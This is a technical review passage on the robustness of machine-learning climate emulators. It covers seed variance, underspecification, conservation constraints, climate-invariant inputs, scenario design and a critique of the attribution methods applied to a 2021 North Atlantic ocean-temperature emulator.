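The problem persists in current models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned six copies of a speech recognition model on 460 hours of audiobooks, starting from identical weights but using a different random seed for each. On held-out audiobooks, the copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. The seed mainly changed the order of the training data and which parts of the network were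 randomly switched off during training (dropout). Most of the variation remained without dropout.

Ginjala and colleagues also measured how unequally each copy served different groups of speakers. Going from 100 to 460 hours of similar, clean speech increased the seed's effect on this inequality. Adding 500 hours of more varied speech then reduced the effect but did not remove it. This suggests that an emulator would gain more from training on several different climates than on a longer record of one climate, although speech is a distant analogy.

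### Two inputs that rise together

A model with two inputs can show how underspecification could affect a climate emulator. Let T be ocean temperature and C the carbon dioxide level, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose they rose together throughout the training period, so that T = C in every example. The model has to predict the temperature over land, y, and the true relationship is y = 1.2T, so in this example carbon dioxide affects land temperature only through the ocean.

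The emulator is f = w₁T + w₂C. Because T = C in the training data, f = (w₁ + w₂)T, and the fit is perfect whenever the weights sum to 1.2. The pairs (1.2, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 1.2) all have zero training error. They also have zero error on any held-out years where T = C, so a test on those years can't distinguish them.

Now raise T by 4 and leave C unchanged. The true change in y is 1.2 × 4 = 4.8. The three pairs predict:

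- (1.2, 0): 1.2 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 4.8;
- (0.6, 0.6): 0.6 × 4 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.4;
- (0, 1.2): 0 × 4 + 1.2 × 0 = 0.

The training method determines which pair the emulator ends up with. Gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. T and C are always equal in the training data, so both weights receive the same adjustments and the difference between them never changes. If training starts at (0, 0), it ends at (0.6, 0.6). If it starts at (0.5, −0.3), it ends at (1.0, 0.2), and the emulator predicts a change of 4.0. If it starts at (−0.2, 0.4), it ends at (0.3, 0.9), and the emulator predicts 1.2. The random starting values therefore determine the predicted response to a warmer ocean, even though they don't affect the final training error.

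The perfect fit with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, is (0.6, 0.6). A preference for small weights helps to make overfitting benign when new data resemble the training data, but here it gives half the correct value.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the general rule for over-parameterised linear regression in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*. Overfitting stays benign after a distribution shift if the new data vary about as little as the training data in the directions where the training data barely varied. If the new data vary a lot in those directions, the error can be large. In the example, T − C was constant in training but changed by 4 in the test.

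Tang and colleagues show that discarding the weak directions can help if the true relationship lies mostly in the strong ones. That condition fails here because the true relationship, 1.2T, equals 0.6(T + C) + 0.6(T − C), which depends equally on the strong direction, T + C, and the weak one, T − C. Discarding T − C therefore leaves the weights at (0.6, 0.6) instead of the correct (1.2, 0). Finding the correct weights requires examples in which T and C differ, or outside knowledge of the physics.

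The emulator in this example is linear, so depth and complexity do not cause the fault. But in a linear model, standard checks reveal it. The correlation matrix of the two inputs has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue means the data cannot determine both weights. Statistical software will usually warn about this or drop one of the inputs. If the correlation is 0.99 instead of 1, the weights have a unique solution, but their standard errors are about seven times as large as for uncorrelated inputs. A scientist who sees such wide error bars knows not to trust the separate effects of T and C.

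A deep network gives no comparable warning. Its response to ocean temperature depends on many weights, and no single weight represents that response. Finding weights that the data can't determine wouldn't help much, because every large network has them. For instance, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. The fault shows up only when someone changes T while holding C fixed, as in the experiment that exposed the carbon dioxide shortcut in ACE2.5-ERA5. Networks trained from different seeds can all learn the same shortcut, so the agreement between seeds that McGibbon and colleagues found doesn't rule it out.

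### Larger networks can be smoother

So far, having many parameters has looked like a weakness. Yet a network may need them to be smooth, meaning that small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model that fits noisy data more closely than the noise level must have

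L ≥ c √(nd/p),

where n is the number of examples, d is the number of input dimensions and p is the number of parameters. The factor c depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit, and the formula leaves out logarithmic terms. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, a model with 10,000 parameters has L of at least 10c. With a million parameters, the minimum falls to c.

The law holds because a smooth function of many variables stays close to its average for most inputs. Any one such function therefore has a very small probability, at most about exp(−nd/L²), of matching n noisy labels. A family of models with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithmic terms. For the family to have a fair chance of containing one that fits, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

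The original proof covered inputs whose extremes are about as rare as those of a bell curve. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends it to some distributions with more frequent extremes, as long as the model is not too large for the number of examples. The paper also reports an extension to sequences in which each input depends on the one before, as in weather data. That extension still requires the statistics of the sequence to stay constant over time (stationarity), which they do not in a warming climate.

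This is a serious argument against equating robustness with few parameters, but the law only sets a minimum and doesn't imply that training will find a smooth solution in a large network. Peter cites a study in which random-feature models, which train only their last layer, stayed fragile at every size. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one could prove that no small change to an input would alter a network's answer. Among ten seeds, the best and worst results were 83% apart.

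Smoothness is also only one kind of robustness. In the two-input example, the Lipschitz constant is the square root of w₁² + w₂². It is 1.2 both for the correct weights, (1.2, 0), and for (0, 1.2), which miss the ocean's effect entirely. The smoothest perfect fit, (0.6, 0.6), has a lower constant of about 0.85 but captures only half of the ocean's effect.

The number of parameters also does not reliably measure how flexible a model is. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter, α. With a suitable α, the sign of the curve can reproduce any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points. Wilson gives the opposite example, a 15th-order polynomial whose training penalises higher powers more heavily. On three test problems, it predicted as well as or better than a 2nd-order polynomial at every size of training set. Nadiga's reservoir network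 similarly beat a smaller linear model on short records.

### What "cannot be assumed" means

The classical theorems guarantee a small gap between training error and expected error, whatever the distribution of the data, only if the class of models is simple enough. Large networks don't meet this condition. But as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a method can succeed without such a guarantee, and large networks often do.

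The claim that the robustness of deep networks "cannot be assumed" is correct in the sense that nobody can infer from a network's size, its fit to the training data or its score on similar held-out data that it will be accurate in a different climate. But the lack of a guarantee does not show that the network will fail. Training could produce the weights (1.2, 0), and an emulator with those weights would be right for every combination of ocean temperature and carbon dioxide.

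Linear emulators lack this guarantee too. The classical theorems apply to simple models only when new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Pattern scaling is better supported because the energy budget of Giani and colleagues explains when it should work. A deep emulator needs comparable support from physics, training data in which the causes vary separately, or direct tests in changed conditions.

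## Whether physical data make emulators easier to trust

Physical data could supply much of this support. Xu and colleagues argued that robustness is easier to achieve in a climate emulator than in an image classifier, because physical data are "less diverse, high quality and controlled". They also raised the objection that the climate is chaotic. Later work has tested both points.

### The case for physical data

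The North Atlantic emulator always receives the same quantity, in the same units, on the same grid, whereas an image classifier may have to recognise a dog from any angle, in any light, even when it is partly hidden. A simulation is also a complete record of what the physics-based model did, with no missing months or changes of instrument, but people label photographs and sometimes get them wrong. Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, checked a year of output from the atmosphere model CAM6 and found that, on average, its rainfall needed a correction of only 0.024% to balance the global water budget.

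Scientists also control a simulation's conditions. Xu and colleagues used a simulation that held greenhouse gases and other outside influences fixed, so all its fluctuations were natural. To get data from a warmer climate, scientists can raise the ocean temperature by 4 °C and run the model again.

Emulators also have the advantage that the laws of physics are the same in every climate. Water vapour will condense under the same conditions in 2100 as it did in 1950, so a correct rule for condensation will still hold, whereas a rule for recognising telephones goes out of date as their design changes. Some wrong outputs, such as negative rainfall, are also physically impossible, so software can detect them without knowing the right answer, or prevent them altogether. A classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog still returns a valid label, so its error can't be detected this way.

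### The case against

Low diversity in the data makes held-out examples easy to predict because they resemble the training data, but it also means the training data contain few unusual conditions.

Climate processes also interact across many scales. Two grid boxes 100 km wide can have the same average temperature and humidity even though one contains a thunderstorm and the other has clear sky. Averages like these don't fully determine the output an emulator has to predict, however much training data there is.

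Chaos makes testing harder, because nobody can predict the weather on a particular day in 2060. Scientists can only test an emulator's averages, extremes and other statistics, which takes a long simulation or many simulations. Small errors can also grow during a rollout.

The observed record is also short. ERA5 provides four maps a day, more than 120,000 in total, but they contain only one long-term warming trend. More maps from the same history would do little to separate the effects of carbon dioxide from those of ocean temperature.

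Finally, Schmidt and colleagues note that the time horizons that matter in climate science extend far beyond what anyone can verify directly.

### Conservation constraints

Developers can discourage impossible outputs by adding a penalty to the training error, or rule them out by building a constraint into the emulator. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues tried both in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (2019), using a network that represents convection and clouds in a climate model. The network takes 304 inputs for each column of air and returns more than 200 outputs. In the version with built-in constraints, it predicts all but four outputs, and fixed final layers calculate those four from conservation laws for energy, water and two kinds of radiation.

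For example, suppose 5 mm of water enters a column and the network correctly predicts that stored water will rise by 1 mm. The final layers then set rainfall to 4 mm. If the network wrongly predicts a rise of 2 mm, they set rainfall to 3 mm, and the budget still balances although both numbers are wrong.

The built-in constraints reduced violations of physical laws to about a billionth of a per cent, and the mean squared error stayed within 3% of the best unconstrained network's. Such violations matter in long simulations, where energy created from nothing could exceed the extra heating from greenhouse gases. The unconstrained network could violate the laws more than a linear regression did.

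But four laws don't determine most of the outputs. In *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020), Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues tested such networks in a simulation with a surface 4 °C warmer than in training. The networks made large errors in the tropics, such as a fivefold overestimate of how much convection moistens the air. Networks that conserved energy and water failed too, because those budgets can balance even when the predicted convection is wrong for a warm, moist column.

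Global emulators often use looser constraints. ACE2 has a corrector that adjusts each prediction, for example by removing negative rainfall and multiplying rainfall everywhere by one factor to balance the global water budget. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, fine-tuned and ran copies of ACE2 with and without it. Without the corrector, 33.1% of rainfall values were negative, and the mass of dry air drifted by up to 1,332 pascals, more than 1% of the atmosphere. With it, no rainfall was negative and the drift was 0.06 pascals, but the rainfall error was 2.5% higher over 10 days and 1.8% higher over 30 days.

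A corrector can even hide errors in the network's total rainfall. Chapman and colleagues fine-tuned CAMulator, an emulator of CAM6, with a similar rainfall corrector. If the water budget requires an average of 3 mm of rain a day and the network predicts 2.4 mm, the corrector multiplies rainfall everywhere by 1.25. If the network predicts 1.5 mm in the same pattern, the factor is 2 and the corrected map is identical. Training compared only the corrected map with the target, so it did nothing to keep the network's own total near the right value.

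The necessary correction grew from 2.4% to 24.1% over 18 passes through the training data, while every corrected output balanced the budget to the computer's precision. When Chapman and colleagues instead scored the uncorrected prediction and penalised its imbalance, the correction fell below 1% within one pass. They did not show that the corrected output had become worse, but a single global factor cannot repair regional errors, and a budget balanced by correction is no evidence that the network has learned to balance it. Chapman and colleagues add that ACE2 trains with the same kind of corrector and that its published checks don't include the size of the correction.

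Constraints can still help with more than the quantities they fix. ERA5 has too much drizzle, and emulators trained on it can reproduce this bias. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025) found that conservation reduced it. Excess drizzle makes the global rainfall total too high, and correcting the total increases the training error, so the network learns to produce less drizzle. Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, found constraints essential for running a learned cloud scheme stably for a decade inside the climate model ICON. They also had to test the scheme repeatedly inside ICON, because good scores on stored data were not enough. *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) concludes that constraints are insufficient for generalisation to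 new climates and can sometimes degrade performance or stability.

### Climate-invariant inputs

A more direct remedy is to describe the atmosphere in variables that change little as it warms. The most important one is humidity. Specific humidity, q, is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Its upper limit, the saturation value q*, rises steeply with temperature, so a warmer climate contains values of q far outside the training data. Relative humidity divides one by the other:

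RH = q / q*(T, p),

where T is temperature and p is pressure. Near sea level, q* is about 20 grams at 25 °C and 31 grams at 33 °C. Air at 80% relative humidity therefore contains about 16 grams of vapour in the first case and 25 in the second. A network trained in the cooler climate might have no examples near 25 grams, but it would have many near 80%.

Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, combined this with two other changes. They replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume of air, and rescaled the heat carried by evaporation according to how far the air near the surface was from saturation. The networks predicted how convection, turbulence and radiation heat and moisten each column of air.

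In the main experiment, they trained emulators on a simulated ocean-covered planet 4 °C colder than a reference climate and tested them on one 4 °C warmer than the reference. They chose the transformations by how well they worked between the cold and reference climates, so the warm climate remained a separate check. The table gives mean squared errors in W² m⁻⁴. The last column gives the warm-climate error for the same type of emulator trained in that climate.

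| Emulator | Trained and tested in cold climate | Trained in cold, tested in warm | Trained and tested in warm climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 643 |
| Linear regression, transformed inputs | 295 | 671 | 650 |
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 362 |
| Network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 | 355 |

The warm climate is harder to predict even for emulators trained on it, so the last two columns give the fairest comparison. Training in the wrong climate raised the error of linear regression by about 18%. It raised the network's error sixfold with the original inputs, but by only 19% with the transformed ones. With the original inputs, the network was more accurate than linear regression in the cold climate but much less accurate in the warm one, as Xu and colleagues feared. With the transformed inputs, it was more accurate in both climates.

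The transformations were less successful when the geography changed. For a network trained on the cold ocean planet and tested on a cold planet with continents, they reduced the error from 1,098 to 297, but linear regression's error was 242. The network's error fell below that, to 224, only after Beucler and colleagues added dropout and a normalisation layer.

All these tests were "offline", meaning that the emulator received correct inputs from a stored simulation and its outputs did not affect what came next. In *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025) tested relative humidity as an input in a running atmosphere model. They trained networks to imitate the model's own convection scheme in the present climate, then ran the model for five years with the ocean 4 °C warmer. Every run was stable. With specific humidity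 as an input, the rainfall error was 0.65 mm a day in the present climate and 0.98 in the warmer one. Relative humidity reduced the error in the warmer climate to 0.85, recovering about 40% of the lost accuracy. It also improved the simulated heat radiated to space but made reflected sunlight less accurate. The benefit was much smaller than in the offline tests, although the model and the set of transformed inputs were also different.

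Germain and colleagues also found that networks trained in the warmer climate did better in the present one than networks trained in the present climate did in the warmer one. One explanation is that mid-latitude air in a warmer world resembles tropical air today, so the warm simulation contains examples of conditions from both climates. If developers can simulate only one climate, a warm one may be the better choice.

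Finding good transformations by hand takes expertise and much trial and error. In *CERA*, Liu and O'Gorman (2025) trained a network to find them. The network compresses inputs from the present climate and a 4 °C warmer one into a few internal variables, and a penalty during training makes the distributions of those variables more similar between the two climates. The network also learns to predict convection and related processes, using correct outputs from the present climate only.

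Liu and O'Gorman measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. In the warmer climate, R² was 0.26 with the original inputs, 0.46 with the hand-made inputs (relative humidity and plume buoyancy), and 0.53 with CERA. CERA scored 0.75 in the present climate, so it still lost a good deal of accuracy in the warmer one. The hand-made inputs also gave more consistent results across random seeds. CERA has so far been tested only offline, and they caution that some processes may have no climate-invariant form.

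### Choosing which scenarios to simulate

Developers who train on simulations can also change the training data. The standard scenarios make it hard to separate causes, because emissions of different substances tend to rise and fall together. An emulator can learn their combined effect without learning what each one does, as in the example with two inputs.

Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, looked for better scenarios with a simple climate model that calculates global temperature from emissions of carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide, sulphur and soot. The model is differentiable, which makes the following loop possible:

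1. Start with an arbitrary emission pathway, simulate its temperature and train a small neural network on the result.
2. Measure the network's error on a fixed set of other scenarios.
3. Calculate how a small change to the training emissions in each year would affect that error.
4. Change the emissions to reduce the error, then return to the first step.

The resulting pathways rise and fall in ways that no government would plan. A network trained on one of them had a median error 53% lower than a network trained on six standard scenarios. This comparison favours the first network, because the loop had used many of the test scenarios to design its pathway. But the method also did well on scenarios that the loop had not used. The hardest were pulses of carbon dioxide alone. Training on the optimised pathway gave an R² of 0.73 on these, while the best R² from any other training data was −0.59,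 which is worse than predicting the average. The network trained on standard scenarios also exaggerated the cooling from sulphur.

Womack and colleagues then ran two optimised carbon dioxide pathways through MESM, a more detailed model that calculates temperature by latitude. They trained one emulator on these two simulations and another on six standard scenarios, then tested both on a second group of policy scenarios. The emulator trained on the optimised pathways had an average error about 33% lower. The pathways were therefore still useful in a different climate model, even though the simple model's temperatures differed from MESM's by up to 2.5 °C in some hot scenarios.

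The results depend heavily on the choice of target scenarios. When the loop used only two idealised experiments, one of them an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, the error across all scenarios was several times the error from training on the standard data. The study also covers only temperature, and nobody has yet tried the pathways in a full climate model. Still, it contradicts the "less diverse" premise, because an emulator trained on one deliberately varied simulation did better than one trained on six similar ones.

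### Simulations and reanalysis

How well the argument from physical data holds depends on where the data come from.

| Premise | Emulators trained on simulations | Emulators trained on reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Less diverse data | True of the standard scenarios, but developers can add variety | True, and nobody can add variety to the past |
| High-quality data | Complete and consistent, but with the physics-based model's errors | Close to observations for temperature and wind, less reliable for rainfall |
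| Controlled conditions | Yes, within the computing budget | No |
| Same laws in every climate | Yes, but the model's approximations may fail in a new climate | Yes, but the record covers a narrow range of conditions |
| Detectable impossible outputs | Yes | Yes, although the data may not balance exactly |

Reanalysis data may not conserve water and energy, because a reanalysis repeatedly adjusts its weather model towards observations, which can add or remove both. An emulator that conserves them must therefore depart slightly from its training data.

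The biggest difference is that developers can choose which climates to simulate. If an emulator trained on simulations fails in a warmer climate, they can discover this, simulate that climate and retrain the emulator. But success only shows that the emulator agrees with the physics-based model. If the model's clouds respond wrongly to warming, an accurate emulator will reproduce the error. Liu and O'Gorman give this as a reason to limit reliance on simulations of warm climates, which are hard to check against observations.

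An emulator trained on ERA5 starts from a better description of the present, but its developers have no observations of a much warmer climate on which to test or retrain it. Comparing it with physics-based models or basic physics can expose an impossible response, such as the atmosphere of ACE2-SOM warming fully in 90 days. But if the emulator and a physics-based model give different responses that are both physically plausible, developers can't tell from the comparison which is right.

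Xu and colleagues trained their emulator on a simulation, so their argument applies to it reasonably well as long as the climate stays preindustrial. The argument is much weaker for the many atmosphere emulators since trained on ERA5, especially when people use them to project future warming.

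## Looking inside one emulator: the ocean temperature study of 2021

To check whether their emulator was robust, Xu and colleagues used feature importance methods, which score how much each part of the input contributed to a given prediction. According to these scores, the emulator depended almost entirely on temperatures close to the place it was predicting. This could reflect how the North Atlantic behaves, or it could come from how the team designed the network and prepared the data.

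### The network and its data

The data came from the last 800 years of a control simulation with CESM2, an American climate model. The seasonal cycle is large but easy to predict, so Xu and colleagues removed it by averaging temperature over a moving 12-month window. The emulator takes 36 successive averages and predicts the average 1, 6 or 9 months after the last one.

The emulator is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across a map. Each filter combines neighbouring cells and uses the same weights everywhere. Early layers shrink the map from 70 by 125 cells to 18 by 32, and later layers enlarge it again. The network is a DenseNet, so every layer in a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block. The last column of the table gives the width of the square of input cells that can affect one output cell. A filter k cells wide adds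 (k − 1) × s to this width, where s is the spacing of the map at that stage, measured in original cells.

| Stage | Filters | Parameters | Width of input area |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | One 5 × 5 | 129,600 | 5 |
| First dense block | Three 3 × 3 | 70,080 | 17 |
| Downsampling | One 3 × 3 | 101,952 | 21 |
| Middle dense block | Six 3 × 3 | 119,136 | 69 |
| Upsampling | One 3 × 3 | 101,952 | 73 |
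| Last dense block | Three 3 × 3 | 49,056 | 85 |
| Final upsampling | Two 3 × 3 | 34,524 | 89 |

The network has 606,300 parameters, or about 474 for each of the 1,280 training samples. The training data contain about 18 target values per parameter, but many of those values are nearly redundant. Nadiga's thirty spatial patterns, which captured most of the variance in the same simulation, would reduce all the training maps to 38,400 numbers. By that measure the network is heavily over-parameterised, although it is much smaller than ACE2.

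Xu and colleagues published maps of the emulator's errors but no overall error score and no comparison with a linear emulator. They studied how the network makes its predictions, and their paper contains little evidence of how accurate those predictions are.

### How the importance methods work

The simplest measure of an input's importance is the gradient, the change in the prediction per unit change in that input. It can mislead when the response levels off. Suppose f(x) equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger values. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 3 raises the output from 0 to 1.

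Integrated gradients solves this problem by comparing the input x with a baseline x′ and averaging the gradient along the straight line between them. The contribution of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1/3, so the contribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1.

DeepLIFT gets a similar result without the integral. It runs the network on both x and x′ and records how much the output of each unit differs. For a unit with input z and output h(z), its basic rule replaces the gradient with the ratio

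m = (h(z) − h(z′)) / (z − z′).

The method combines these ratios backwards through the layers. The contributions Cᵢ of all the inputs add up to the total change in the prediction:

Σ Cᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

In the example the ratio is 1/3, which again gives a contribution of 1.

These methods explain a single number, such as a classifier's score for "dog", but the emulator predicts a whole map. Xu and colleagues therefore chose one output cell at a time and scored all 315,000 inputs for that cell. This gave them 36 heat maps, one for each input month. To find out which months mattered most, they added up the absolute contributions in each heat map:

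M(m) = Σ |C(m, c)|,

where C(m, c) is the contribution of cell c in month m and the sum covers all cells.

The 2021 study compared four methods of producing heat maps. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepLiftShap gave almost identical maps. Guided backpropagation, which calculates a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, highlighted a larger area. The rest of the study used DeepLIFT.

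The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them, DeepLIFT and DeepLiftShap, were the same calculation in this study. DeepLiftShap averages DeepLIFT's results over several baselines, but Xu and colleagues gave it only baselines of zero.

### Local influence and the removal test

The predictions for ocean cells depended mainly on a small neighbourhood around each cell. The latest input map contributed by far the most to predictions one month ahead, while earlier maps contributed more to predictions six and nine months ahead. Xu and colleagues examined only some ocean locations, but the monthly contributions followed almost the same curve at each of them. Averages over the whole training set showed the same patterns as single examples.

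They then removed a small region from the input maps and ran the emulator again. The prediction changed only near the boundary of that region, and elsewhere the effect was "literally zero". This test doesn't use importance scores, so it is good independent evidence that the network responds locally.

Xu and colleagues interpreted this result in two conflicting ways. In their abstract, they took it as evidence about the climate, suggesting "a dominant role for local processes and a negligible role for remote teleconnections" (physical links between climate anomalies in distant regions). But when they discussed the removal test with climate experts, they concluded that it contradicted existing knowledge, because distant places should have an influence. They then treated the missing teleconnections as a fault of the network and considered adding a layer to fix it.

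There are physical reasons to expect both local and distant influences. Verma and Urban, in *Deep Learning Forecasting of High Latitude Climate Variability*, note that the subpolar North Atlantic has large thermal inertia, so its temperature changes slowly and past temperatures help predict later ones. They also note the influence of the overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north and returns cold water south at depth.

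### How much of the locality comes from the design

The network's input area is 89 cells wide, so an output cell can depend only on input cells up to 44 cells away in each direction. For a cell in the middle of the map, this includes all 70 rows and 89 of the 125 columns, so the design permits fairly distant links. Beyond 44 cells, however, the removal test had to give exactly zero, whatever the network had learned.

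Even within that area, the design favours nearby cells. A cell at the far edge can influence the prediction only by a route that moves in the same direction at every filter, whereas a nearby cell can do so by many routes. If all the steps were equally likely, the influence passing through every filter would have a standard deviation of about 9 cells in each direction, and the influence bypassing the dense blocks would have one of about 3 cells. An untrained network of this kind would therefore respond mostly to nearby cells. Training could change that, but only if distant information clearly improved the predictions.

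Xu and colleagues also explained a prediction for a cell on land, which serves as an unintended control because there is no ocean temperature to predict there. They blanked out the result afterwards. The monthly contributions to this prediction showed no preference for recent months, so the preference at ocean cells probably came from training. But the contributions still came from the cell's neighbourhood, as one would expect if the emulator's design, rather than its training, made it rely on nearby cells.

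The network's design may also explain why the curves are similar at different ocean locations. The first layer combines the 36 months using the same weights everywhere. If the network were linear, the curves would be identical away from the edges of the map. The nonlinear parts allow some variation, as the land cell shows, but a convolutional network is poorly suited to testing whether the ocean's memory varies by location.

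Smoothing the data makes local information even more useful. The last input and the target are both 12-month averages, so they share 11 months when the forecast is one month ahead, 6 months when it is six ahead, and 3 when it is nine ahead. Even if each month's temperature were independent of every other month's, the correlation between the last input and the target would be 0.92, 0.50 and 0.25 at these three lead times. The emulator can therefore do well one month ahead by nearly copying the last map.

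The overlap may also explain part of the apparent longer memory, because the last map is less informative at longer lead times. Older maps can also help the network undo some of the smoothing, because the difference between two successive averages is one twelfth of the difference between two single months a year apart. This effect is unrelated to the length of the ocean's memory.

Finally, the inputs cover little beyond the North Atlantic, so the study could not have detected most of the influence of the tropical Pacific. A distant event may also have already changed the local temperature by the time of the forecast, in which case local temperature would be enough for a good prediction even though the cause was far away. The evidence supports a claim about this network, but not the abstract's conclusion about the climate.

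### Checks on the explanation methods

Repeating the analysis on an untrained network is a simple way to separate the effects of training from those of the network's design. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed this for image classifiers. If a heat map looks the same after the trained weights are replaced with random ones, it does not reflect what the network has learned. A related test uses a network trained on shuffled labels. According to a review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation fails these tests because its heat maps are independent of both the weights and the training data. Xu and colleagues were therefore right not to rely on it, but they report no such tests of DeepLIFT.

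*Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) used untrained networks in this way when measuring how much rainfall contributed to flood forecasts for Miami-Dade County, Florida. The 90th percentile of the contribution was between 0.47 and 1.74 cm in the trained models but at most 0.15 cm in untrained copies, so most of the contribution came from training. The same comparison for the ocean emulator would show how much of its locality existed before training.

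Even a method that passes this test may give the wrong scores. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) built a test with known answers. They generated a million artificial maps of ocean temperature, each with 458 cells, and gave every cell its own nonlinear function. The quantity to predict was the sum of these functions, so they knew exactly how much each cell contributed.

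The network explained about 99% of the variance in new examples, compared with 65% for linear regression. Scores from integrated gradients had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions, compared with about 0 for plain gradients. Plain gradients correctly measure how sensitive the prediction is to an input, but this differs from how much the input contributes. For example, in a linear model with a weight of 1.2, an input of zero contributes nothing to the prediction, but the gradient is still 1.2.

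This is encouraging for the methods that Xu and colleagues used, but the test conditions were favourable. Mamalakis and colleagues trained on 900,000 maps, and their artificial system had no interactions between cells. They also didn't test DeepLIFT. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) extended the approach to convolutional networks that classify images of circles and squares.

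The scores also depend on the baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), in which a network calculated global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a baseline of 0 °C everywhere, the explanation highlighted the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, it highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans, because the scores now measured how much each region contributed to making the year warmer than preindustrial times. Xu and colleagues used a baseline of zero. If their inputs were departures from the average, a cell at its average temperature would receive a score of zero, however strongly the network responded to that cell.

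Higgs and colleagues also tested whether explanations of accurate networks are physically correct. They trained a small network to forecast the chaotic Lorenz system, with an R² of 0.9999. Since they knew the system's equations, they could calculate what each type of explanation should have shown.

The system moves around two lobes and sometimes crosses between them. The network's forecasts were less accurate in the unstable region between the lobes than on them, but its explanations were closer to the physics there. Errors grow slowly on the lobes, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities there and still forecast well. The smoothed temperature of the North Atlantic also changes slowly, so good forecasts of it may be weak evidence that a network has learned the right physics.

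For some full-scale models, scientists can compare explanations with an adjoint, a program that calculates how sensitive a physics-based model's forecast is to each of its inputs. Higgs and colleagues review two such comparisons. In 2025 Jorge Baño-Medina's group found that the intensification of a storm, Xynthia, depended on the same narrow band of moist air in both an AI weather model and a physics-based model. In 2026 Tian and colleagues found that the AI weather model GraphCast produced a spurious response at the location they had perturbed. GraphCast also exaggerated the effect of moisture about tenfold. The hybrid model NeuralGCM had noisy sensitivities that varied from one vertical level to the next.

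### Good explanations that did not transfer

In *Transferability and explainability of deep learning emulators for regional climate model projections*, Baño-Medina, Iturbide and colleagues (2023) compared explanations of the emulators' predictions with the emulators' performance under changed conditions. They emulated a regional climate model, which simulates one area in fine detail using a global model's output at its edges. Their convolutional networks used coarse maps of wind, humidity, temperature and pressure-level height to predict daily temperature around the Alps on a much finer grid.

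The study compared two ways of training the networks. One used the regional model's own output as input, averaged onto a coarse grid. The other took its input directly from the global model, whose weather on a given day can differ from the regional model's. Both used data from 1996–2005 and 2090–2099 for training and 2041–2050 for testing. The typical error was about 1 °C for networks trained on regional output and 2 to 3 °C for those trained on global output.

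Integrated gradients also favoured training on regional output. Networks trained this way depended mostly on conditions near the target location, and the pattern was similar whichever global model had driven the simulation. Networks trained on global output often depended on distant or misplaced areas, and the pattern changed from one global model to another. The locality in the regionally trained networks is more informative than the ocean emulator's, because their last layer connects every part of the map to every output cell, so they could have used distant inputs but mostly didn't. However, Baño-Medina and colleagues discarded contributions below 0.15% of the total, so they could have missed a weak influence spread over many cells.

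They then applied each network to a global model that had not supplied its training data. The networks with sensible explanations produced large biases, as did the others. The regional model differs from each global model in a different way. For example, it may be warmer than one and colder than another. A network trained with one global model has no information about how the regional model would respond to another, so its explanation can look right for the training data even though its predictions will be wrong for other global models.

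### Which kinds of robustness inspection can test

Gradients are useful for studying small changes in the input because they directly measure how the prediction responds. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are less suitable. In the example of a response that levels off, both give the input x = 3 a contribution of 1, although a small error in that input would not affect the prediction. A gradient, however, applies only to the starting conditions used to calculate it.

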